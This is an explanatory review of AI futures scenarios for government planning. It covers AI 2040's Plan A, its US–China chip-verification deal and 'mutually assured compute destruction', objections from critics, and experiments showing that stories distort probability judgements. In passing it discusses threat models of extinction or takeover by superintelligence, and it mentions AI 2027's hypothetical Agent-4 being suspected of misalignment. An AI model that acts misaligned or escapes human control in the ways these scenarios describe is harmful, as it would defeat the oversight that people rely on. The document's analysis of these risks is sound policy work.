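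Then they describe each government capability as an action and a target, such as containing the deployment of a model. They judge whether it is relevant to each scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it, and whether anything could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects. A government can then choose a rule for setting priorities, such as favouring capabilities that help in many futures without doing much harm, or those that matter most in the worst cases.

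Coordination did well under most of the rules they tried, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top almost every time. But by their count, mobilising institutions could change the outcome of a crisis in only 4% of scenarios, and containing deployment could in 32%. All but one of the capabilities they rated would have to be prepared in advance.

In this small pilot, the team itself rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. A full version with 28 scenarios would have 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario, each needing several judgements, preferably from more than one expert. The results show that the method can work, but they should not be read as a list of capabilities to acquire.

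Mengesha and colleagues accept that the method doesn't remove the problem of choosing variables. A different team would choose different ones and find different needs. Counting every scenario equally also gives more weight to the kinds of crisis with the most scenarios. An earlier American planning list had 15 scenarios, 12 of them related to terrorism. On that list, a capability useful only against terrorism would help in 80% of scenarios, and one useful only in the other three would help in 20%, whatever the real risks were.

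The criticism of the British set is fair but a little harsh, because the office deliberately left departments to work out the implications. Mengesha and colleagues themselves say that exploring possible worlds may be a necessary first step. Although they are an outside group, they also used the British set in their own work, checking their scenarios against its five futures. Every scenario fitted at least two, though most fitted Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

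### Weaknesses in the underlying forecasts

In an April 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues at RAND examine the forecasts that scenario writers draw on. They find that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because AGI hasn't arrived, and that success with short-term questions may not carry over. Small teams build the most influential models, and few outsiders test them systematically. Critics did find errors in AI 2027's models within weeks, but they were volunteers who happened to be interested.

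Measurement is another weakness. Tests of AI ability often stop being useful within two years because the best systems get nearly everything right. Some tests are also not independent enough of AI developers. OpenAI, for example, paid for a mathematics benchmark and had access to most of its problems.

The most serious gap for government scenarios is the lack of a validated model connecting what AI can do with what happens to the economy. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while for the full automation of labour it was 2116. A scenario that goes straight from the first milestone to mass unemployment therefore leaves out the 69-year delay implied by these researchers' forecasts.

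One limitation of the review is that language models drafted most of the text, though researchers directed them and corrected mistakes, including references to papers that didn't exist. The review also synthesizes published work without adding new data, and it largely assumes that AI investment and progress will continue. It mentions long stagnation but doesn't develop it, so a planner would need other sources to prepare for a future like Plateau.

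Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to decide which scenarios deserve attention, and linking them to choices. For example, an official considering limits on open-weight models needs to know how those limits would change the chance of a major cyberattack. She can't learn this from the British set or Plateau, because the British scenarios leave out British policy and the Plateau endings change too many things at once.

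Sarma and colleagues also want governments to agree in advance on signs that would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. This would fill a gap in capability-based planning, which identifies what a government should be able to do but not when to pay for it. They don't want the signs to trigger policies automatically, because people will dispute their meaning at the time. They note that AI has already passed several milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, none of which led to a dramatic change in policy.

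## AI 2040: a scenario used to argue for a policy

The Government Office for Science left British policy out of its stories so that departments could try out their own. The AI Futures Project instead wrote the policy it wants into the plot of *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026, and described what it thinks would follow. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues had insisted that they weren't recommending anything. In its launch post, the team says the new story depicts what should happen rather than what will, though it considers the story plausible enough to aim for.

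Plan A is based on the team's forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 if governments don't act. The team expects a race to superintelligence on that timeline to end either in human extinction or with a tiny group controlling the most powerful AIs. Under the plan, governments delay superintelligence until 2040.

### The steps of the plan

In the scenario, a series of alarming new AI models convinces the American government by the late 2020s that it has lost control of events. It still fears that China would overtake the United States if only the United States slowed down, so the two countries make a deal in 2029. Scott Alexander, who contributed less to this scenario than to AI 2027, explains how the deal works in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

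Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to hold even if both try to cheat. They start by tracking AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow each new one to a licensed buyer. The team estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in data centres too big to hide and sales records help to trace the rest. The chips go into licensed data centres, where each country can check what the other is computing.

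Companies also have to publish their AI research, including how they design and train their models. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, explains that this would speed up safety research, expose dangerous practices and make the deal easier to enforce. Publishing the research also helps dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

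If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the other's new computers. The team calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine. According to an essay by Algorism, rival powers install devices in each other's data centres that can enforce a pause, and the newest computers are located on territory the other side can reach.

In the early 2030s the two governments gradually raise a shared limit on how capable AI may be. In the middle of the decade they stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts. They keep the expert-level AIs in guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. The economy booms, and Americans receive an annual dividend that grows from $25,000 each in 2033 to $1.6 million each in 2035. Around 2040, once people are sure they can trust the AIs, they give the AIs the final say over matters such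 as nuclear weapons. The AIs then build superintelligence.

Alexander explains why the plan doesn't wait much longer. Arms-control agreements tend to fall apart within a few decades, and some within a few years. A government that had hidden the missing 1.5% of chips might build a dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms will also eventually let people train such an AI on equipment small enough to hide.

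The team compares Plan A with four others. In Plan B, America sabotages its rivals' AI projects to gain time. In Plan C, the leading developer uses up its lead by slowing down. Plan D continues the race, and Plan S shuts down the development of more advanced AI.

### What a story can test

The team had explained in October 2025 why it wanted to present a policy as a story. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals sound good until someone tries to write a plausible story in which they work. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that nobody could do better by changing only their own actions. If a government in the story acts against its own interests for no stated reason, the plan probably has a flaw.

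One of the team's examples is the proposal to beat China to AGI. The essayist Gwern asked what America would do next if it won by a year. It could hack Chinese AI projects, sell China access or simply enjoy the economic growth, but someone who only writes "win the race" doesn't have to say which of these it should do.

Another example is a law that makes AI companies liable for harm. The team imagines it in force in AI 2027, when OpenBrain suspects that Agent-4 is misaligned and DeepCent is two months behind. The law would do little to resolve OpenBrain's dilemma. A supporter could reply that she is worried about criminals misusing AI, and that in that future the courts would still exist to enforce the law. The team accepts this answer and thinks the two sides can then usefully argue about which future is more likely.

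A simple agreement shows how the method works. Suppose a paper proposes that America and China both pause AI development, and that each country scores the outcomes like this (the numbers are invented):

| | The other country keeps the pause | The other country breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pause | 10 | 0 |
| Break it secretly | 15 | 4 |

The writer asks what China does next. If America keeps the pause, China scores 15 by breaking it and 10 by keeping it. If America breaks it, China scores 4 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. China therefore does better by breaking the pause in both cases, and so does America. If both follow their incentives, the story ends in a race, with 4 points each.

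So the writer adds inspectors. If they catch a country cheating before it gains anything, both countries go back to racing and score 4. With a probability *q* of getting caught, cheating is worth 15 − 11*q*, which is less than 10 once *q* is above about 45%. But the inspectors need equipment to determine what a data centre is computing, and nobody has finished building it. Alexander thinks it would take one or two years, so someone would have to start by 2027 or 2028 to have it ready for a deal in 2029.

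The AI Futures Project found this gap in its own draft. It had wanted the two countries to agree to a pause before either built a superhuman coder, then realised how much harder that would be without ways to verify the pause. It added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop verification technology, and says this also changed its policy priorities.

The writer might also let each country destroy both sides' computers, which would leave each with 2 points. If a country were certain to be punished this way when caught cheating, the inspectors would need to catch only 38% of cheating. But a country that has caught its rival scores 4 by racing and only 2 by destroying the computers, so the rival may not believe the threat. The writer therefore needs to give the country a reason to carry it out, for example that its leaders have come to see the race itself as deadly.

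The team admits that stories can mislead their writers too. A writer can become more confident while glossing over the confusing parts, and people tend to think events are more likely when they can easily imagine them. The team therefore treats a plausible story as a minimum requirement, like the blueprint a builder submits when bidding for a contract.

### The writer also plays China

A writer who uses a scenario to look for flaws in her own plan also decides how everyone in the scenario reacts to it. Alexander acknowledges that the team made America wise "by narrative fiat" while requiring its rivals to behave believably, but the team also decided what counted as believable.

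AI 2040 includes a scene set in 2031 in which a Chinese company gets promising results with AI that keeps learning on the job. Because all research is public, the rest of the world notices. American regulators are alarmed, because they approve models by studying them before release, and these models would keep changing afterwards. Chinese regulators think the work is fine. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban, provided America adopts one too.

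*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay that quotes this scene, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes. If Xi had refused, the American president would have had to either allow research he considered dangerous or destroy much of both countries' economies. The critic argues that countries sign agreements largely to avoid this kind of raw bargaining, and would hesitate to sign one without rules.

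The team replied that it had debated how much structure to include and still preferred to let countries work things out case by case. It thought that public research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present even without further rules, and it invited the critic to propose better ones. This is a fair defence of the deal as an improvement, but it doesn't explain why either country would sign. The story shows that a dispute could end well, but the writers produced that ending by having Xi give way.

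The scene does show a conflict within the plan. Publishing research lets everyone see dangerous work early, but it also gives the results to any secret project using the hidden 1.5% of chips. AI 2040 mentions this danger, which a short list of principles could easily have obscured.

Readers of the 2025 post had raised related problems. One commenter thought it made little sense to ask about equilibrium when leaders act on ego or whim. The AI Futures Project team answered that the question was only a sanity check, and that a plan could rely on a president behaving irrationally if someone gave a good argument that he would. Another commenter pointed out that every story assumes certain people have the authority to decide, and that the plan may fail because nobody has that authority. A commenter on AI 2040 noticed that the government in the scenario never simply takes over the AI companies,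 although voters might well like the idea.

Having other people play the other countries would be a partial remedy. The team says its tabletop exercises produce stories roughly in equilibrium because each player pursues the aims of their role. The team drew on such exercises for AI 2040 but still chose which moves to keep.

Opponents could also write their own versions. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) notes that nobody has publicly worked through the rival plans in nearly as much depth, and asks for competing scenarios. Such scenarios would make comparisons fairer, but a group writing about its own policy may illustrate the policy instead of testing it. For example, ARI, an American policy group, has written about a fictional company, Unicorn AI, to show how its own blueprint for governing AI might work. The most informative story about Plan A might come from someone who wants China to win and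 writes the Chinese side accordingly.

### The odds that the team gives its own plan

The story comes with supplements on the plan's assumptions, rival plans and how the deal might decline. These attach probabilities, which the main story can't do. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that individual members of the team give Plan A a 3–15% chance. They also estimate about a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Timewell's column *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) reports that team members think Plan D, the continued race, is the most likely, at 25–50%.

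Together, the first two estimates imply a roughly 2–8% chance that governments adopt the deal and that it is still in good shape ten years later. Someone who reads only the main story, in which the deal survives from 2029 to 2040, could easily think the chances are higher.

Friedman gives the team credit for honesty but says that a stress test can't assume the political change on which the policy depends. A scenario can still test whether a deal would work once signed. But Plan A needs political will every year, to let in inspectors, enforce the limits and resist cheating, so testing whether the deal would hold in 2035 partly means testing the will that the team assumed in 2029. Algorism, which otherwise admires Plan A, similarly says that the plan's weakest point is how people behave, not the technology.

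A plan with low odds can still be a good one if the alternatives are worse. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the team, thinks that Plan A is unlikely but worth pushing for, partly because even a weaker version would help. However, Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had tried a deal, because chips would have piled up during the slowdown.

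How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI is without a deal. Suppose that an optimist and a pessimist both accept the 48% chance of collapse, but estimate the risk of catastrophe like this (these numbers are invented):

| | Without a deal | If the deal lasts | If it collapses | Overall risk with the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 10% | 2% | 40% | 20% |
| Pessimist | 70% | 10% | 90% | 48% |

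The deal doubles the optimist's risk, so only the pessimist should want it. The threat of destruction is supposed to fix this by removing the extra chips if the deal fails. If it worked perfectly and a collapse returned the optimist to a 10% risk, his overall risk with the deal would be about 6%, and he should support it too.

### Objections to the deal

Much of the plan therefore depends on governments carrying out the threat when they should, and only then. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares this threat with nuclear deterrence, which depends on radar that clearly shows whether missiles are coming. With AI, the warning might come from a panel of experts who disagree. A government could also have other reasons to use the weapon. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, China could gain an advantage by destroying both countries' computers, and American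 leaders who foresaw this would refuse to sign.

China might not want the deal either. In the scenario, it accepts because it is losing. The critic put America's actual lead in AI at about eight months and listed many industries in which China is ahead, from batteries to industrial robots. A rising power might not believe it needs such an intrusive agreement to survive. The team conceded that its argument would be much weaker if China caught up or didn't recognise the danger of being a few months behind, but added that America would then have more reason to want a deal. This reply is weaker than it seems, because both countries have to want the deal at the same time.

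Another objection was surveillance, because inspectors would be able to see what AI data centres were doing at a time when most of the economy might depend on them. The plan lets some consumers use AI without the company storing their requests, but the critic calculated that it limits the fully private systems to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip. The limit for systems with no such protection is 100 billion, a million times as high. The team answered that surveillance would be worse under Plans B, C and D. It also said that the plan would still work reasonably well with far more private use and without its ban on new open-weight models.

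That reply usefully separates the details from the core of the plan, but it didn't satisfy people who reject the forecast. In Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a survey of responses, the writer Ramez Naam accepts that the team means to prevent authoritarianism but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He thinks a rapid takeoff is improbable, but says evidence for one would change his mind. The journalist Timothy Lee found the whole story so implausible that he didn't know where to start.

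Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected from the other direction. He called AI 2040 the best concrete vision of a good future he had seen, but doubted that humans working with AIs would find the right way to make superintelligence safe. He thought Plan A might still produce enough evidence to persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S.

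Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thought the two camps were really disagreeing about how fast AI will progress. He was unsure himself, and suggested that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and consider a slowdown only if enough of them appeared. Sarma and colleagues had made a similar suggestion to governments. Mowshowitz liked the idea but doubted that anyone would keep to such an agreement, because people have ignored many earlier warning signs.

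The forecast of superintelligence does well on the test for hidden assumptions. Specialists dispute this key assumption, but nearly all of these critics recognised it and said whether they accepted it.

The responses that Mowshowitz collected came mostly from AI researchers, forecasters, technologists and bloggers. A security official might have asked different questions, such as who would guard a switch that could disable another country's data centres. In *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader wondered who the scenario was for, since politicians neither know nor care about some of its stranger ideas. The team had partly anticipated this. According to Alexander, the team moved a passage about how to auction galaxies out of the main text to avoid putting off Washington policymakers.

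### Whether readers could tell recommendation from forecast

Most readers recognised that AI 2040 was a recommendation. Buteau titled his piece *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, the legal publication Lawfare introduced the scenario as a "policy roadmap", and the Axios journalist Ashley Gold called it a prescription. Many reporters covering AI 2027, by contrast, had trouble with a distinction that the story made only in a footnote.

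Readers found it harder to classify the individual parts. According to the AI Futures Project, adopting Plan A is the recommendation, but the effects that follow are predictions. Alexander's account adds assumptions and storytelling choices to the mixture:

| Part of the story | How the team means it |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence in 2030 without a deal | A forecast |
| American leaders act wisely | An assumption that lets the story go ahead |
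| China accepts the deal | A judgement that this is plausible |
| Rapid growth and a large dividend | Predictions of what would follow |
| People trust AIs with the final say around 2040 | A recommendation, if the AIs are safe by then, with a speculative date |
| Superintelligence soon afterwards | A date chosen to keep the story moving |

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped to improve the plan before publication, called it an optimistic forecast. He complained that readers couldn't tell which parts the team wanted and which it had included for realism. Similarly, the international body that supervises AI in the story makes wise decisions, and the critic of the deal couldn't tell whether the team expected this or only hoped for it. Larsen pointed to a supplement that sorts the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. That helps a careful reader, but if a consultant on the project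 and a critic who quoted it at length were both confused, a busy official probably would be too.

The 2040 date drew criticism. In a forum discussion, *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, one participant strongly objected to handing control to AIs in little more than a decade. But Alexander says that if the AIs need until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence is safe, people should give them that time, and that the team would recommend going slower if the evidence supported it. Mowshowitz reports that the team, like Ngo, would prefer a slower handover than the one it depicted. Ngo suggested removing every date after the deal takes effect. Mowshowitz disagreed because he expected critics to complain just as much if the dates were missing.

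Summaries also left out the order of events. Gold told her readers that the group wanted to slow everything down. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok dismissed the plan as another call to pause and work out what to do. Larsen replied that it recommends advancing quickly to AIs as capable as top human experts, and pausing only then. Tabarrok answered that the plan's first recommendation was still to buy time, which is true. The deal prevents the much faster progress that the team expects without it, so whether a reader counts the plan as a slowdown depends on how fast they expect AI to progress otherwise.

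The team has since produced shorter versions for people who won't read the story. Timewell lists tentative proposals for domestic regulation from August and a one-page summary from September. Kokotajlo's Senate testimony at the end of September left out China, so a senator could support its requests to American companies without accepting the rest of Plan A. The testimony therefore also didn't explain how the team proposes to stop China from overtaking the United States during an American slowdown.

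## Experiments on what stories do to judgement

The AI Futures Project has admitted that people tend to think events are more likely if they can easily imagine them. Psychologists have tested this finding since the 1970s, mostly with short texts about elections, illnesses and diplomatic crises. They assigned people to different versions at random, so a difference between the groups is probably due to the text. The readers of *AI 2027* were not randomly assigned, so if their views differ from other people's, we can't assume the scenario is the reason.

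### Why a longer story can seem more likely

In July 1982, 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul estimated the chance of a break between the superpowers. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked the other group how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The average answer was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating.)

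The two averages contradict each other. Every future with both an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension, so the suspension must be at least as likely as the combination. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Psychologists call a breach of this rule a conjunction error. They call it the conjunction fallacy when one person compares the two possibilities directly and still judges the combination more likely.

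Even if relations could break down only after an invasion, the first group would have had to more than triple its estimate to remove the contradiction. If half of all breakdowns would have had some other cause, an estimate of 0.47% for the combination implies 0.94% for the suspension, nearly seven times the first group's estimate.

Other questions gave smaller differences in the same direction. The forecasters put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Among 245 Canadian students, the estimate was 2.2% for a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America and 3.1% for a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

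Tversky and Kahneman think causes are especially misleading because people naturally ask how likely an effect is given its cause. An invasion of Poland might well have ended diplomatic relations, and this higher probability raises people's estimate for the whole story, even though the invasion itself was unlikely. Another of their questions supports this. They asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Of 115 students, 58% chose the second. When the question was about one man's heart attack and a different man's age, which are unrelated, the figure fell to 29%.

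A plot should therefore mislead people more than an equally long list of unrelated predictions. In *AI 2027*, the theft of Agent-2 makes the later panic about slowing down easy to believe, and the panic makes the committee's vote easy to believe. The forum essay *Burdensome Details* applies the same research to futurists. It stops a story at an arms race and asks how the teller knows the other country will be China.

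The Istanbul result doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Reading about an invasion may have made the second group exaggerate the risk, or it may have reminded them of a real danger that the first group had overlooked. Tversky and Kahneman also believe that people underestimate outcomes that could come about in many unlikely ways, because none of them makes a good story. Someone who had never thought about the theft of an AI model may be right to think a crisis with China more likely after reading *AI 2027*. But she would be wrong to think a crisis caused by a theft more likely than a crisis with any cause.

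Tversky and Kahneman accept that detail can make a forecast more valuable, even though it also makes the forecast more likely to be wrong. For example, a forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% may be more valuable than one of 3% to 12%. Lifland defended the detail in *AI 2027* in much the same way. Tversky and Kahneman recommend scenarios for stimulating the imagination and for establishing that something could happen, but think they can be highly misleading as the main way of estimating probabilities.

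### Questions that reduce the error

The best-known conjunction problem describes Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. When 142 students were asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

Critics have argued that many of these people were not reasoning badly. In ordinary conversation, someone who offers "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" seems to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, and "probable" can mean something like "believable". Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule out such readings. When they changed the first option to a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they asked people which option they would bet on to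 win $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller.

These versions lowered the error rate a good deal, so wording probably explains part of the original result. It is a less convincing explanation for the forecasters in Istanbul, because each of them saw only one version and answered with a percentage, with no second option that could suggest an unintended meaning.

The heart attack question responded much better to changes in format. In the following versions, students estimated how many men in the survey had had a heart attack, and how many both were over 55 and had had one:

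| Form of the question | Students | Gave the higher figure to the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, with an estimate of the share over 55 first | 159 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, with an estimate of the number over 55 first | 360 | 11% |

Organisers of AI exercises could use the last version by asking an official to picture 100 possible futures and say in how many someone steals a leading AI model, in how many there is a crisis between America and China, and in how many both happen. If she answers 30, 20 and 25, she will probably notice that the third number can't be larger than the second.

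The format would make her answers consistent, but they could still be badly wrong. Nobody can survey 100 futures to check them, as one could survey 100 men. Readers of a published story also rarely see its ending and full plot side by side. Tversky and Kahneman therefore consider tests with separate groups, like the one in Istanbul, more realistic than direct comparisons.

The error rates are weak evidence of how often readers of scenarios make mistakes, because the experimenters wrote their problems to produce errors. When they left out the description of Linda's personality and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone answered correctly.

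### Which expertise protects people

Medical knowledge did not appear to prevent doctors from making errors in judging probability. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 specialists in internal medicine short case descriptions and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. The doctors tended to rank paralysis together with shortness of breath as more probable than paralysis alone, although a combination of symptoms cannot be more probable than either symptom by itself. Across five such cases, doctors made this error in an average of 91% of direct comparisons.

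The doctors probably didn't misunderstand the question, because 60 of the 62 who answered a follow-up understood that a patient with one symptom might have others too. When the experimenters showed another 24 doctors their errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and they didn't defend their answers.

Knowledge of statistics helped under some conditions. When Linda's two possible jobs appeared in a list of eight statements, 85% of doctoral students in decision science made the error, almost as many as the 89% of students with no statistical training. In a plainer version, where people rated the options on a scale, 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error, compared with 82% of an earlier group of untrained students. In the percentage version of the heart attack question, 28% of students with some statistics made the error, compared with 65% of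 those without.

Statistical training seems to help people apply the rule once they notice that one possibility contains the other, but it doesn't make the longer story feel less plausible. When separate groups judged the shorter and longer versions of Linda's possible job, so that nobody saw both, the decision scientists ranked them much as the untrained students did.

Specialists in AI can therefore be good critics of a scenario's premises and still overestimate how likely the whole scenario is. An expert on chips might correct the story's estimate of computing power, find the rest believable, and never consider how likely it is that all of it happens. Forecasters who question the premises of *AI 2027* use a different skill from the one these experiments tested.

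### Imagining the outcome

A story may change people's expectations even without a persuasive chain of causes. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either that Jimmy Carter had won or that Gerald Ford had (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory rated him more likely to win than did those who imagined a Ford victory. Asking students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference.

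In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of its win-loss record did not differ, even though the two outcomes are closely related. Both experiments compared people who had imagined opposite outcomes, so they can't show whether imagining shifted one group's expectations or both.

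Carroll attributes the results to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. The experimenter had only told the students to picture one of the candidates, Carter or Ford, winning, which gave them no new evidence about the election.

RAND's players also follow an instruction when they spend two hours dealing with rogue AI agents. RAND says the goal is preparedness, not prediction, but saying so may not stop players from finding such an attack more likely afterwards. The experiments were on students, so they don't show how strong the effect would be on officials, who have more experience and more reason to be careful. RAND could easily measure this by asking players how probable such an attack is before and after each session.

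Imagining an event can also affect what people do. Gregory and colleagues (1982) found that homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe when a company offered it. Emergency planners might welcome this effect, since an official who has pictured a crisis may be readier to pay for backup systems. But it becomes a problem if she then spends too little on dangers that no exercise has helped her picture.

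### Tetlock's exercises with political experts

Consultants sell scenarios to businesses as a cure for overconfidence, on the theory that a manager who has imagined several futures will be less sure of the one she expects. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried the method on political experts, having them work through many ways in which Canada might break up or the Japanese economy might develop. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results for Econlib (2006).

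Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes has to happen. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. Each path, such as Alberta drifting towards the United States after Quebec leaves, seemed more likely as the experts pictured it in more detail, and they didn't lower their estimates for the other paths enough to balance this. They also raised their estimates for events that did not happen, so the exercise made them less accurate.

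Scaling the answers back to 100% would not undo the damage. Suppose that an expert changes her estimates like this (the numbers are invented, apart from the total):

| Outcome | Before | After the exercise | Scaled back to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 80% | 78% | 49% |
| Only Quebec leaves | 15% | 50% | 32% |
| Canada breaks up further | 5% | 30% | 19% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

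Her final answers are consistent, but she now thinks Canada is about as likely to break up as to survive, even though she has heard no news from Canada in the meantime. Two of the three outcomes describe a break-up, and she has spent most of her time imagining those.

A set of AI futures could affect a minister's staff in the same way, particularly if most of its stories are dramatic and none has a probability attached. The Centre for Future Generations and the British government's science office both left probabilities out of their sets, so users don't have to check whether their private estimates still add up.

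Tetlock divides experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who are more open-minded and draw on many ideas. Foxes are usually better forecasters, but in this exercise the foxes who specialised in the country concerned made the largest errors. They knew enough to imagine each path in detail and were willing to take it seriously, whereas the hedgehogs dismissed the odd paths.

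The hedgehogs, experts strongly committed to a theory, were right for a poor reason. Tetlock and Lebow's *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, a series of studies of professional observers of world politics, found that they were also more likely to reject suggestions that history had nearly gone differently. Such experts will resist instructive scenarios as well as misleading ones. Dismissing *AI 2027* within a minute is therefore no sign of good judgement about AI, though a careful reader who engages with every branch may need more protection against being swayed by its details.

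### Scenario training that helped

Tetlock also worked on the study that provides the best evidence on the other side, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). In the first year of a contest sponsored by an American intelligence research agency, from September 2011 to April 2012, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. The volunteers then forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011.

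Both courses took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to look at how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence.

Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened. Someone who gives 90% to an event that happens scores 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. If it doesn't happen, she scores 0.9² + 0.9², or 1.62. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question earns 0.5. These are the averages for forecasters who worked alone and for those in teams:

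| Forecasts made | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, first week of a question | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone, middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| In teams, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams, middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| In teams, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Overall, probability training beat scenario training, which beat no training. Both differences were statistically significant, but the benefit of scenario training was modest and mostly came early, when people knew least about a question. A drop from 0.44 to 0.41 on a yes-or-no question is roughly the difference between giving the right answer a 53% probability and giving it 55%. In the last week, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams.

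This result can be reconciled with the Canadian one. The course warned people against overpredicting change, incoherent scenarios, and probabilities that add up to more than 100%, the mistake Tetlock's experts had made. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of imagining futures from the value of these warnings. Unlike readers of a finished scenario, the trainees also made up their own futures and had to turn them into numerical forecasts that would be scored.

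Working in a team helped more than scenario training did. By the last week of a question, untrained people in teams scored 0.22, compared with 0.31 for untrained people working alone, although the teams had also received some guidance on standards of evidence and constructive criticism. The teams in the tournament argued about whether an event would happen, whereas players in tabletop exercises mostly discuss what to do about an event that the organisers have announced.

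For the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept the most effective methods and dropped scenario training. A government that wants better forecasts from its officials should probably teach them about probability rather than scenarios. It might still use scenarios to find out which questions to ask.

### Stories about the reader's own life

A story can also persuade someone without changing her estimate of anything. She may come to feel that a danger concerns her, or decide that the government should spend more on preventing it. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, tested this with a system that helps a person write a story with AI about her own life if some future event happened. The participant first answers questions about her circumstances. Language models use her answers to write an opening and plan a plot, then suggest short continuations that she can accept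 or ignore as she writes.

The first experiment, on science funding, had 1,007 participants. One group spent about six minutes writing about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. A second group read a ready-made story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment. A third used the system to write about an irrelevant topic, either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours.

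The second experiment, with 894 participants, followed the same plan for a cyberattack on satellites. Its ready-made story was a scenario from a NATO workshop about how such an attack would affect everyday life. The table shows how far the people who wrote about their own lives differed from the other two groups, in standard deviations:

| Compared with | Closeness, science | Attitudes, science | Closeness, satellites | Attitudes, satellites |
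|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Writing about something irrelevant | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.90 | 0.67 |

"Closeness" means how relevant the issue felt and how clearly people could imagine its effects on them. "Attitudes" covers questions such as how much the government should spend. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 means the average person in the writing group felt closer to the issue than about 64% of those who read the ready-made story. A difference of 0.54 corresponds to about 71%.

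The personal stories made both issues feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed attitudes much more on satellites than on science. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people already had firmer opinions about science funding. It had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellites in the previous two years, and political ideology explained about six times as much of the variation in people's attitudes to it. They did not vary how firm people's opinions were, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

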